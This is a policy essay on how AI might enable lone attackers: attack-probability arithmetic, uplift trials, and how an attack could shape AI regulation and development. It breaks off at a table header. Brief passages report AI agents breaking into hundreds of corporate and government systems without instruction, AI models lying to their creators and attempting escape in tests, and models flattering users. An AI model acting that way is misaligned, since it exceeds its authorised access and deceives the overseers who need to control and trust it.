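We can roughly estimate how the chance of an attempted attack grows with the number of people capable of it. If N people can carry out a certain kind of attack, and each tries in a given year with probability p, then each has a 1 − p chance of not trying. The chance that nobody tries that year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

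Estimates of N are rough even for today's experts. Karnofsky quotes testimony to Congress that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome, and adds that others might think the number is lower. Esvelt (2021), also testifying to Congress, estimated that more than 5,000 people with doctorates could make most known viruses for which instructions exist. He started with two million people who had earned a relevant doctorate over thirty years, and assumed that one in twenty had any of the necessary training and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough. Raising either fraction to one in ten would double the estimate.

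Nobody has a good estimate of p. For illustration, the table below uses one in a million and a success rate of one attempt in ten. The last row is also illustrative, and shows the result if AI made 3 million people able to attack.

| People able to attack | At least one attempt in a year | At least one success in a year | At least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
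| 30,000 | 3% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 3 million | 95% | 26% | 95% |

With 30,000 able people, these inputs imply a successful attack about once every 330 years. With 3 million, they imply one about every three years, even though nobody has become more violent.

When p is this small, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, which is the average number of attempts per year. Insurers use a similar model for rare disasters. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe a basic version in which events occur at random at a steady average rate, and the loss from each doesn't depend on the others. They call it simplistic and see a further problem for AI, because analysts can't yet list everything that might go wrong.

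### Where the arithmetic is weak

The formula treats attackers as independent, but killers copy one another. If one attack inspires several more, attempts will come in clusters. For the same long-run average, clustering produces more years with no attempts and more years with several. Would-be attackers may also face the same obstacle, such as an AI company's filters, and the company could stop a thousand of them in a day by repairing one flaw.

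It also assumes that everyone has the same fixed intent. If Amodei is right about the negative correlation between ability and intent, the people AI newly enables would be more willing to attack than today's experts are. If one in 100,000 made an attempt each year, rather than one in a million, 3 million people would make about thirty attempts.

But one in a million may be much too high. Luca and colleagues counted about 6.5 American mass shootings a year in a population that averaged roughly 285 million, or one a year for every 44 million people. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt in a year among 3 million able people would be 7% instead of 95%, and it would take around 100 million able people to reach 90%. Mass shootings are an imperfect guide, since some people who would never use a gun might use a germ, and probably far more would use a gun but never a germ. Still, the comparison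 shows how much the 95% figure depends on a made-up rate.

The history of biological attacks only loosely limits p, the chance that a person able to start a pandemic tries to in a given year. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried in the past 25 years. If 30,000 people had been able to throughout that time and p were one in a million, there would have been a 47% chance of seeing no attempts. At four in a million, that chance falls to about 5%. A much higher p therefore looks unlikely for today's experts, unless far fewer than 30,000 people had the ability. The record provides little evidence about people who lack it.

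The assumption of equal skill may be the weakest. Suppose one expert attempt in ten succeeds but only one novice attempt in a thousand does. Three million novices would then add only as much risk as the 30,000 experts already pose, about 0.3% a year. If AI also tripled the experts' success rate, the risk from experts would rise to 0.9% a year, and the main danger would come from people who could already have carried out an attack. Novices would then become the larger danger only if more than three in a thousand of their attempts succeeded. The skill of a novice with a good AI model is therefore one of the most important unknowns in the argument.

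### Why attackers stick to guns and bombs

CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Terrorists choose these weapons because they reliably produce fear and headlines, whereas a failed experiment with a new one wastes money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its members. Al-Qaeda spent years on chemical and biological research but never demonstrated a serious ability to use either kind of weapon.

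This is good evidence about organisations, which have a reputation and a future to protect, but weaker evidence about individuals. A lone attacker may care less about reliability, though he is also likely to have less patience. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that a biological attack might take months of careful work, could infect the attacker, and wouldn't satisfy the military fantasies that attract many killers. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists have sometimes prepared for years, and that the wrong combination "only has to materialize once". He says he would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

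Terrorists' caution about new technology may not keep them from using AI, either. CSIS thinks they usually adopt technology once it is cheap and common, as the Islamic State did with social media, and chatbots are now both. According to CSIS, Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in the Delhi bombing of November 2025 used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a rocket. That fits CSIS's prediction that AI will make low-level attackers modestly more competent without greatly increasing sophisticated attacks.

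### What the cult's failures show

Both sides often cite Aum Shinrikyo. The cult wanted to kill large numbers of people, had plenty of money and recruited trained scientists. Its attempted biological attacks are not known to have hurt anyone, and its sarin killed far fewer people than it might have. If a well-funded team failed at so much, a lone novice with a chatbot seems unlikely to do better.

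*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the cult failed because it understood its weapons poorly and that a powerful enough AI could supply the understanding. That is a reasonable reply as far as understanding goes, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Scientists mostly learn these skills by working beside other scientists. Such tacit knowledge is hard to put in writing.

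People also draw different conclusions from the large number of trained biologists. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) notes that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This shows that people with the skill seldom want to use it for killing, as Karnofsky and Amodei also say, but not what would happen if people who do want to kill gained the skill.

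Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. Experiments can help with part of that question by measuring how much AI adds to the abilities of people who have no wish to hurt anyone.

### The trial with 153 novices

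The most direct experiment so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they brought 153 people with little laboratory experience into a real laboratory and gave them five tasks that resembled stages of work with viruses. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet and leading AI models of the time, or the internet without AI. Otherwise, the keenest or most capable people might have chosen to use AI, making it look more helpful than it was.

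Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to support a conclusion. According to Transformer, participants often named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any chatbot.

The trial does not show that AI was useless, because so few people in either group finished that even a large effect would be hard to see. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI group might have finished instead of five, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. In one of them, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical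 task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

More than nine in ten novices failed the core tasks with or without AI, and those tasks were only part of what an attacker would have to do. The participants were volunteers who could stop whenever they liked, so a determined attacker might persist for much longer. But he would have to work in secret, without the equipment and safe conditions that the organisers provided.

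### Other tests of uplift

In an exercise published by the research institute RAND in 2024, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Carpenter and colleagues recount that access to a language model made little difference to how viable the plans were, and they ask whether the same teams would do better with later models.

Anthropic's figures suggest that they might. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, the company's measurements showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. That sounds very different from the result of the laboratory trial, although Hong and colleagues couldn't rule out a doubling. Anthropic had also tested people on written plans, and a plan can improve a great deal without the person who wrote it getting any better at laboratory work.

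Models do extremely well on some written tests of practical knowledge. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio introduced a set of virology troubleshooting questions designed to test the tacit knowledge that scientists gain from experience. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test. Jasper Götting, who worked on it, now wonders whether some of this knowledge only seemed impossible to write down because no single person could hold it all in mind.

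The models of mid-2025 beat experts on paper but gave novices little help in the laboratory, perhaps partly because a novice doesn't know what to ask, can't describe what has gone wrong and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. When Google and Anthropic asked experts to probe newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. Their answers flattered users, left out details and showed poor strategic judgement, according to Transformer. That pattern would make AI more dangerous in the hands of another expert like Ivins than in those of the man at the station.

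### Stronger models, and attacks without a laboratory

People who worry about novices can reply that the trial tested models from mid-2025. Models had already improved by the time Hong and colleagues published, and they have improved much further since. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Laboratory trials take months to organise and run, so better models will nearly always have replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear. The trial is therefore weak evidence about later models, though it is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn novices into virologists.

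AI agents could weaken the finding in another way. A chatbot only answers questions, whereas an agent can plan a project, use specialised software and check its own results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects scientists will soon pass their questions to agents that choose the right biological tools and explain the output in plain language. Such an agent could address questions a novice wouldn't think to ask, but it couldn't do the physical work. Robotic laboratories are starting to take over some of that work, but Transformer reports that complex biological work has too many steps for them to automate fully.

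Cyberattacks don't need a laboratory. An AI model can write and run an attack itself, so the user's lack of practical skill matters much less. Claude carried out most of the Chinese espionage campaign, and a single person may have carried out the theft from Mexican government bodies. If AI helps novices attack computers sooner than it helps them handle germs, the first lone attackers to do great damage may be hackers.

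Cyberattacks would probably kill far fewer people than biological attacks. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), another Carnegie paper, cites an estimate that the NotPetya attack of 2017 cost $10 billion. Karnofsky thinks annual damage could reach tens of billions if attacks like it became much more common, while a catastrophic biological weapon could cause trillions in damage. Amodei expects defenders to have a better chance of keeping up in computing than in biology, because a germ spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment have to reach enormous numbers of people. Officials have warned of cyberterrorism for decades, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. The American and British governments blamed NotPetya on Russia's military.

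### More than whom?

The claim that lone individuals matter more than groups and states could mean that AI increases their abilities the most, that they are the hardest to stop, or that they will do the most harm. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

A beginner has more to gain from a chatbot's advice on basic virology than a state with its own weapons scientists does. But the laboratory results suggest that, at least in 2025, beginners couldn't make much use of such advice. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers, but one of its examples was a disgruntled virology researcher, who would also be acting alone. The argument about individuals therefore doesn't depend on novices. A lone expert already has scientific skills and can plan in secret, and AI might replace the colleagues he would otherwise have to ask for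 help.

The case that individuals are hard to deter is strong, and even sceptics accept much of it. CSIS doubts that AI will transform terrorism, but it says the bigger danger from biological weapons comes from nihilistic individuals, cults and others who want mass death rather than political change. Cults complicate the contrast between individuals and groups, because Aum was an organisation and was about as hard to deter as any lone killer.

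It is much less clear that individuals will do the most harm. Karnofsky's second paper proposes six AI abilities that should trigger strong precautions. One is guiding a non-expert through making a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Two others might help states with moderate resources build far more destructive weapons or match the best intelligence services at hacking. Amodei says we should worry about the use of AI to seize or hold power, probably by governments and other large organisations, "likely substantially more so" than about destruction by individuals and small groups.

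Whether lone individuals matter most affects which safeguards are worth adopting. Reliable filters and checks on customers might stop most amateurs. A government could train its own model, or steal an existing model's parameters and remove the filters, so Karnofsky wants much stronger security for models that would be useful to a state. A lone expert is hard to stop with either approach, because his questions look like ordinary research and he has every right to ask most of them.

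## Whether an attack would slow or speed up AI development

A frontier developer needs computing power, money, skilled people and permission to train a better model. An attack would change the pace of development only if it changed one of these. A fifteen-year sentence for misusing a chatbot changes none of them, so the killings at the station could cause an uproar without changing the next model's schedule.

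A law can also delay the release of AI models without slowing their improvement. Suppose a new law makes companies wait three months for approval before they release a model, but lets them train the next one in the meantime. The public then gets every model three months late, but the models improve as fast as before. A limit on computing power does slow development, and its effect grows each year. If a company had planned to triple its computing power every year and the law only lets it double, after three years it has 8 times what it started with instead of 27 times.

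### Limits on release and training

Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that an attack would slow American AI development. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, so he thinks AI is more likely to make an ordinary attack deadlier than to produce a plague. By his count, the Boston Marathon bombers killed five people and the Oklahoma City bombers 168. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. AI development already polls badly with Americans, and data centres poll worst of all. If a chatbot had visibly helped with an attack, the industry would therefore have little public support, and the rules that followed could be unpredictable and heavy-handed, while Chinese developers wouldn't have to obey them.

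Brobst's argument about public opinion is persuasive, and so is his worry about unpredictability, because investors can plan around a strict rule more easily than an unknown one. But he was writing to persuade AI companies to take conventional weapons as seriously as biological and chemical ones, so he had reason to make the consequences of ignoring him sound severe. Most of the measures he fears would also restrict what companies sell and to whom, rather than what they train.

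Limits on releasing a model mostly delay it. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 lasted 19 days, and a company can keep using a withheld model to help build its successor. The company loses some sales but can still sell its older model, so the loss is serious only if customers switch to a competitor that doesn't have to wait.

Requiring a licence to train AI models would be a bigger obstacle, though how much bigger would depend on how often the regulator refused one. The law might add only some paperwork if the licensing test were a formality, or amount to a ban if nobody knew how to pass it. Unless somebody had already drafted the test, legislators would have to decide how strict to make it in the weeks after an attack, when they would be least able to.

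Liability may do little to slow the largest AI companies. Suppose the families of the sixty people killed at the station each win $20 million from the company whose chatbot helped the killer. The total of $1.2 billion is about sixteen times the Remington settlement over Sandy Hook, but it equals only eleven days of sales for a company that sells $40 billion a year. (These figures are invented, apart from Remington's.) The company would probably spend money on better filters and more reviewers long before it considered training a weaker model. A small developer might not survive the same judgment, and a developer of open-weight models couldn't fix copies that people had already downloaded. Heavy damages could therefore remove some competitors while the leading companies continued their work.

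### Data centres and public consent

Losing public consent could slow AI more than a limit on releasing models would, because local opposition can block the data centers that supply computing power. A local council can refuse a building permit because residents are angry, without the evidence a court would need that AI materially helped the killer. Many residents will already have objected over electricity bills or noise, and an attack would give them another reason and perhaps new allies.

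Some of the anger is already violent. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the counterterrorism centre at West Point, reports that someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre project, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". No court has yet established the allegations in the cases the article describes. Such attacks might frighten councillors into voting against data centres, but they might also discredit peaceful opponents and persuade governments to protect data centres as critical infrastructure.

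Even a successful local revolt would take time to slow AI development. Builders would finish the sites already under construction, and companies could move later projects to another state or country. Local refusals would begin to limit training perhaps two or three years after the attack, when Downs would expect most people to have lost interest. Local revolt is the most plausible route to a serious slowdown without a national law, but it requires many communities to stay angry for years.

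Companies may also slow down by choice. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause training of its most advanced models because of safety concerns. No terrorist had used the models in an attack, but AI agents from OpenAI and three other companies had broken into hundreds of corporate and government systems that year without being told to. A developer can't easily blame a user for that kind of event, so it might stop training sooner than it would after a customer misused its system. However, a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes.

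### Why an attack could bring in money

When Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used Claude, it argued that it should keep developing such models because the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. The reasoning is that attackers will get capable AI from somewhere, so defenders need AI that is at least as good, and holding back the next model would hurt the people trying to stop the next attack. Defenders include banks, hospitals and governments, which can pay far more than criminals can. Anthropic's financial interest in this conclusion doesn't make it wrong.

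The autumn of 2026 provided some evidence that a scare over AI might speed up its development. People disclosed so many critical software flaws in October that the month became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees it as the point when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. His best guess is that it drew more people and resources into repairing software. He also cites a report that cyberattack responders were under strain, which he takes as a sign of the system working. None of this suggests that the scare made anyone want less AI, but much of the extra work presumably fell to human engineers, so it isn't clear how much of the money reached AI developers.

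The demand for defensive AI would depend on the kind of attack. After a cyberattack, buying better defence largely means buying AI, because AI can find security flaws. After an epidemic, some of the money would go to AI that helps design vaccines, but much more would go to laboratories and hospitals. After the station attack, the government would probably want more guards, cameras and police. AI could help search the footage, but that wouldn't require a frontier model.

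The anthrax letters led to a huge expansion in biodefence research, but AI has less room for a similar expansion because it is already well funded. The $20 billion that xAI raised in January 2026 would have covered about three and a half years of American civilian biodefence at the level of 2006 to 2013, before adjusting for inflation. If developers are already buying all the advanced chips they can get, extra government money might mostly raise their price.

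Governments can offer AI companies things that investors can't, including land, electricity and secret data, and they can override a local council that has refused a permit. If Washington decided that data centres were essential to national defence, it could undo the slowdown that public anger had begun to cause. Government contracts also protect companies politically, because a company whose model guards the power grid would be difficult to shut down, even if its chatbot had given information to a killer.

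### The fear of falling behind

Brobst's last step, that limits on American companies would benefit China, is a version of an argument politicians were making long before the attacks of 2026. The US vice president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, though it never became law. Opponents of regulation would therefore also have a proposal ready after an attack.

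In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow innovation much, and racing without them makes the country more secure.

Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country may permanently give up its rules for a lead that lasts only months. On the cost of rules, he relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, which generally finds small effects on competitiveness and sometimes finds that rules encourage innovation. On security, he argues that deregulation helps dangerous abilities spread to adversaries and terrorists because it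 removes the safety tests, screening of DNA orders and liability that might contain those abilities.

The figures on the performance gap are useful but somewhat unreliable, because two models can get similar scores on a test when both are near the top of it and still differ a good deal in what they can do. A lead of a few months might also matter enormously if the leader could use its AI to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. In that case, Abiri would be wrong to treat a short lead as nearly worthless.

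The evidence from environmental law also supports some AI rules better than others. Limits on exhaust fumes changed how companies built cars, but not how many they could make. Requirements to test models and report incidents are fairly similar to those limits. A limit on computing power is much more like a cap on the number of cars, and good design could not remove all of its burden on companies.

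Abiri and Brobst disagree less than they seem to. Brobst fears heavy-handed, unpredictable rules, while Abiri defends well-designed ones. A panicked legislature is more likely to produce the rules Brobst fears, so Abiri's reassurance applies mainly to rules prepared before the attack, and Brobst's warning mainly to a country that has prepared nothing.

### Rules with little effect on pace

Requiring AI companies to report dangerous customers, or to publish a threshold for reporting them as Canada's Bill C-34 would, costs them some money. A thousand extra reviewers at $100,000 each would cost a company $100 million a year, a very small expense for a large developer. Brobst himself urges AI companies to help police and intelligence agencies find suspicious accounts, even when the users' conversations don't break the companies' rules.

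Surveillance could have small effects in both directions. Police forces that wanted to search more messages would buy AI to do it, which would bring developers some revenue. But Brobst thinks compulsory data collection would make AI less appealing to consumers, and some of them might switch to a model they could run at home.

Rules of this kind may be the usual response to AI-enabled terrorism if CSIS is right that AI's effect on extremists will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A long series of slightly more competent attacks would give governments repeated reasons to extend monitoring, but perhaps never a good moment to propose limiting AI training.

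### Three months

Suppose Congress did agree to keep the most capable hosted models off the market. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best hosted models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

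If a limit covers only hosted models and open-weight developers keep up their pace, it keeps an ability from attackers only until the limit ends or open-weight models gain the same ability, whichever comes first.

| How long the limit on a hosted model lasts | Time gained with a three-month gap | Time gained with a six-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 19 days | 19 days |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
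| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months |

If downloadable models trail the best ones on sale by three months, as Raschka estimates, a twelve-month limit would, for its last nine months, keep the ability only from people who rely on hosted models. Anyone with enough hardware could download an equivalent. Extending the rule to American open-weight models wouldn't help much, because the Chinese model is closer to the frontier. Canada introduced its bill 120 days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A model as good as the best one on sale on the day of an attack could be free to download before a government moving at that speed had published a draft.

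The gap may be larger in cybersecurity, where it matters most. Raschka's figure comes from general benchmark scores, while Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Some developers of open-weight models also train them on the output of hosted models, so withholding the hosted models might slow those developers down. A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time, as the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview could. A delay that Congress imposed simply to show that it had acted would not give anyone such defensive work to do.

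### Forecasts of the first major attack

In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by four researchers. A pre-mortem imagines that something has already gone wrong and works backwards to find out why. Stephen Casper, one of the four, told Pazzanese that they call an event major if it kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They based those figures on thresholds in some frontier AI laws. The station attack would qualify because it killed sixty people, but the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight and injured 27, would not.

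The pre-mortem concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack will probably involve either a poorly safeguarded hosted model or an open-weight one. This forecast is sensible and bears directly on blame, but it would be hard to refute after an attack with a hosted model, because few people would describe safeguards as good once they knew they had failed.

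The pre-mortem covers mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that might lead to an attack. Distributors tend to get less attention in arguments about blame. If a killer used a Chinese open-weight model, an American court might have trouble reaching the developer, but the website that supplied it could well belong to an American company. A government that had failed to act on warnings would have reason to direct attention to the developer or distributor.

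*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that when government auditors tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all four produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. These results would make it hard for the largest companies to plead ignorance after an attack. They could also make it easier for legislators to regulate the whole industry, because no large company could easily present the failure as a competitor's problem. But they could help a company in court by showing that its safeguards were no worse than anyone else's.

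Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophe, and that they considered a large cyberattack the most likely trigger. Executives expect quick demands for tougher regulation, and some people in the industry think a serious incident could happen within six to twelve months, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Are Planning For 'The Day After.'* (2026). These opinions are informed, but companies that expect a backlash also have good reason to prepare proposals they could accept, which makes it more likely that a law would pass quickly and less likely that it would be severe.

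Political Wire's *AI Companies Plot ‘Day After’ Scenarios for Public Revolt* (2026) predicts that no preparation would save AI companies from being broken up once Americans associated AI with collapsing infrastructure. Any break-up would probably be slow. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. An AI company could train many generations of models in that time.

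The 2025 edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted that an AI-enabled attack would be serious enough for NATO or the United Nations to hold an emergency meeting. Because NATO is a military alliance, its members would be more likely to use such a meeting to discuss retaliation and better defences than limits on AI training.

### What survey experiments suggest

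Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks, Cyber Threats, and Attitudes toward Cybersecurity Policies*, showed 1,022 Israelis invented television reports of cyberattacks on national infrastructure. The reports increased support for strict cybersecurity rules, mainly by making people feel more threatened. People who saw a deadly attack tended to want the government to warn citizens about attacks, while support for official oversight was higher among those who saw an attack in which nobody died.

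In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Shandler, Gross and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only deadly attacks produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained that support better than fear did.

Neither experiment was about AI, and people who have just watched a mock news report may not feel the same way three months after a real attack. Still, the results make it doubtful that more deaths automatically produce more support for regulating a technology. Deaths also make people angry, and angry people want to retaliate. After the station attack, the killer would be dead or in prison, so the public's response would depend largely on whom else they could find to retaliate against.

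### The same deaths with different attackers

The table gives the most likely consequences of three versions of the attack, assuming that the station is in the United States and that sixty people die in each. In the first, an American plans the attack with an American company's hosted chatbot. In the second, he uses a Chinese open-weight model. In the third, agents of a hostile state carry out the attack with AI's help. These attacks are hypothetical, so every entry is an inference from the cases and arguments above.

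| Attacker and model | Blame | Law | Investment | Pace of American AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, US hosted model | The killer, then the company | Filters, reporting duties, damages; perhaps tests before release | Monitoring of users | Slightly slower, if it changes |
| American, Chinese open-weight model | The killer, then China and the sites that supplied the model | Limits on foreign models; tighter controls on chip exports | American alternatives to Chinese models | Unchanged or slightly faster |
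| Hostile state, any model | The state | Sanctions; tighter export controls; more secrecy | Military AI and cyber defence | Faster |

An attack that used a hosted model would give people who want regulation their easiest case. The company has records, assets and executives whom politicians can summon, as OpenAI found after Tumbler Ridge. It also has the chat log, which might show that its staff missed a warning. Even then, most of the likely laws would concern customers and filters. Development would slow noticeably only if legislators also required tests that a company could fail, or if many communities began refusing data centres.

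If the attacker used a Chinese open-weight model, public attention would turn to China almost at once. The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) already describes such models as part of an influence campaign that China "will not have to run" because the rest of the world will download the models. The article is about propaganda, but politicians could easily adapt its argument to an attack. They might ban the model from American websites, which would do little about copies people already had. American companies that sell hosted models would probably support the ban, and might ask Congress to restrict American open-weight models too. These restrictions could slow the spread of AI without slowing the leading developers.

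If a hostile state were behind the attack, people would direct most of their anger at that state. Few would have patience for a debate about model testing during a confrontation with a foreign power, and anyone who proposed a limit on American developers would have to explain why it didn't help the enemy. The military would want better AI quickly. The main exception would be an attack so frightening that both governments agreed to restrict the technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with some weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. An attack that killed sixty people at a station would be unlikely to lead to such an agreement.

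The choice of model affects the outcome, as well as the attacker's identity. The first two versions have the same attacker with the same motive, but they lead to different laws because he used a different model. To separate the two influences, we also need a case in which a hostile state uses an American hosted model. The nearest is the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, which led to a hearing in Congress but no law on AI models. If the hackers had killed sixty people, legislators would surely have asked why an American company had served them, and might have required it to verify its customers, but they would still have directed most of their anger at China.

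The attacker seems to matter most for who gets blamed and where the money goes, and the model for what kind of law is possible, but neither determines the response alone. After lone gunmen committed massacres at Port Arthur and in Texas, Australia banned some weapons, while Texas trained more teachers to carry guns.

What people believe about the attacker in the first few weeks may also matter more than the truth. After the September 2001 hijackings, senior American officials such as Donald Rumsfeld pushed for an attack on Iraq, which had no part in the hijackings. The anthrax letters added to the sense of danger, although the FBI eventually blamed an American scientist. If the public believed for the first month after the station attack that a foreign government was responsible, Congress might fund a large military AI programme before anyone found the killer's laptop, and would be unlikely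 to cancel the programme afterwards.

The effect would also depend on the country attacked. Most leading developers are American, so a massacre in Belgium or Canada would put pressure on a legislature with little control over how they train their models. That legislature could fine the developers, require filters or ban their products, and it might do so readily because few local jobs depend on them. Even then, the developers would lose only part of one market. Congress could slow them down far more, but its members would also hear far more often that doing so would give China the lead.

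## Whether regulation needs an attack

Many people who want strict AI laws expect politicians to do nothing serious until a disaster forces them to, and some say they hope for a small one. If they are right about politicians, campaigners should concentrate on being ready for a disaster. Otherwise, waiting for one could waste the years in which a law would do the most good.

### The case for waiting

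A politician who votes for a safety law today annoys a rich industry, and if the law works, voters never see the attack it prevented. After an attack, doing nothing is politically riskier than passing the law.

Public worry alone doesn't seem to be enough to bring about regulation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Congress has passed no law to slow it. An attack could make that concern a priority, and would show worried people how many others share their worry.

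California provides the best evidence for this view. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. Opponents could call the harms hypothetical because nobody had died, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

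### Why waiting may not work

People interpret events through beliefs they already hold. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. In this scenario, one hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Yudkowsky and Soares recall in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in tests, and most people were indifferent.

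Misuse needs less interpretation than that. Anyone can understand a chat log in which a killer plans a massacre, and Canadian ministers called in OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge without needing a theory of AI risk. But such a log would give legislators little reason to think training the next model was dangerous.

A disaster might also come too late to prompt regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not recover from a rogue superintelligence, so any AI disaster we survive will involve a much weaker system and may teach governments the wrong lesson. Others reply that clumsy failures should come well before fatal ones, because companies keep retraining and replacing their models, which are very good at some tasks and poor at others. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, support that reply.

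With misuse, regulation can come too late for more ordinary reasons. If the first big attack involves an open-weight model, no later law can retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Legislatures are also slow, even when they are willing to act. New York's passed an AI safety law in June 2025 that takes effect in January 2027.

Some campaigners object that nobody should hope for deaths, least of all people trying to prevent them. They are right, but that doesn't make the prediction false, and emergency planners expect earthquakes without wanting them. There are also practical risks, because campaigners who expect a disaster to win support for regulation may stop trying to persuade people themselves, and a politician who learns that a group has been waiting for deaths is unlikely to trust its draft bill.

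Concern about AI is also growing without mass casualties. Lost jobs and higher electricity bills could create political pressure, although the resulting laws may be about jobs and electricity. It is hard to tell how much concern would have grown without any shocks, because the September poll followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had hacked other companies.

Even someone who thinks an attack is a likely route to a strict law has reason not to rely on one. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major attack each year, and half of such attacks lead to a strict law. Someone who only waits has about a 23% chance of getting that law within five years. If campaigners also have an independent 10% chance each year of winning it without an attack, the figure rises to 54%. (All these inputs are invented.)

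### Laws that came without a massacre

Several American states have passed AI safety laws even though no AI-enabled attack has killed people on a large scale. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The law requires every large frontier developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must describe how the developer tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do when a model passes a threshold (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and other critical incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

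New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text but gives developers 72 hours to report. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments news site. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

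The federal government has an agreement instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that each company is asked to adopt: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

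| Measure | Binding? | In force | What it requires | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
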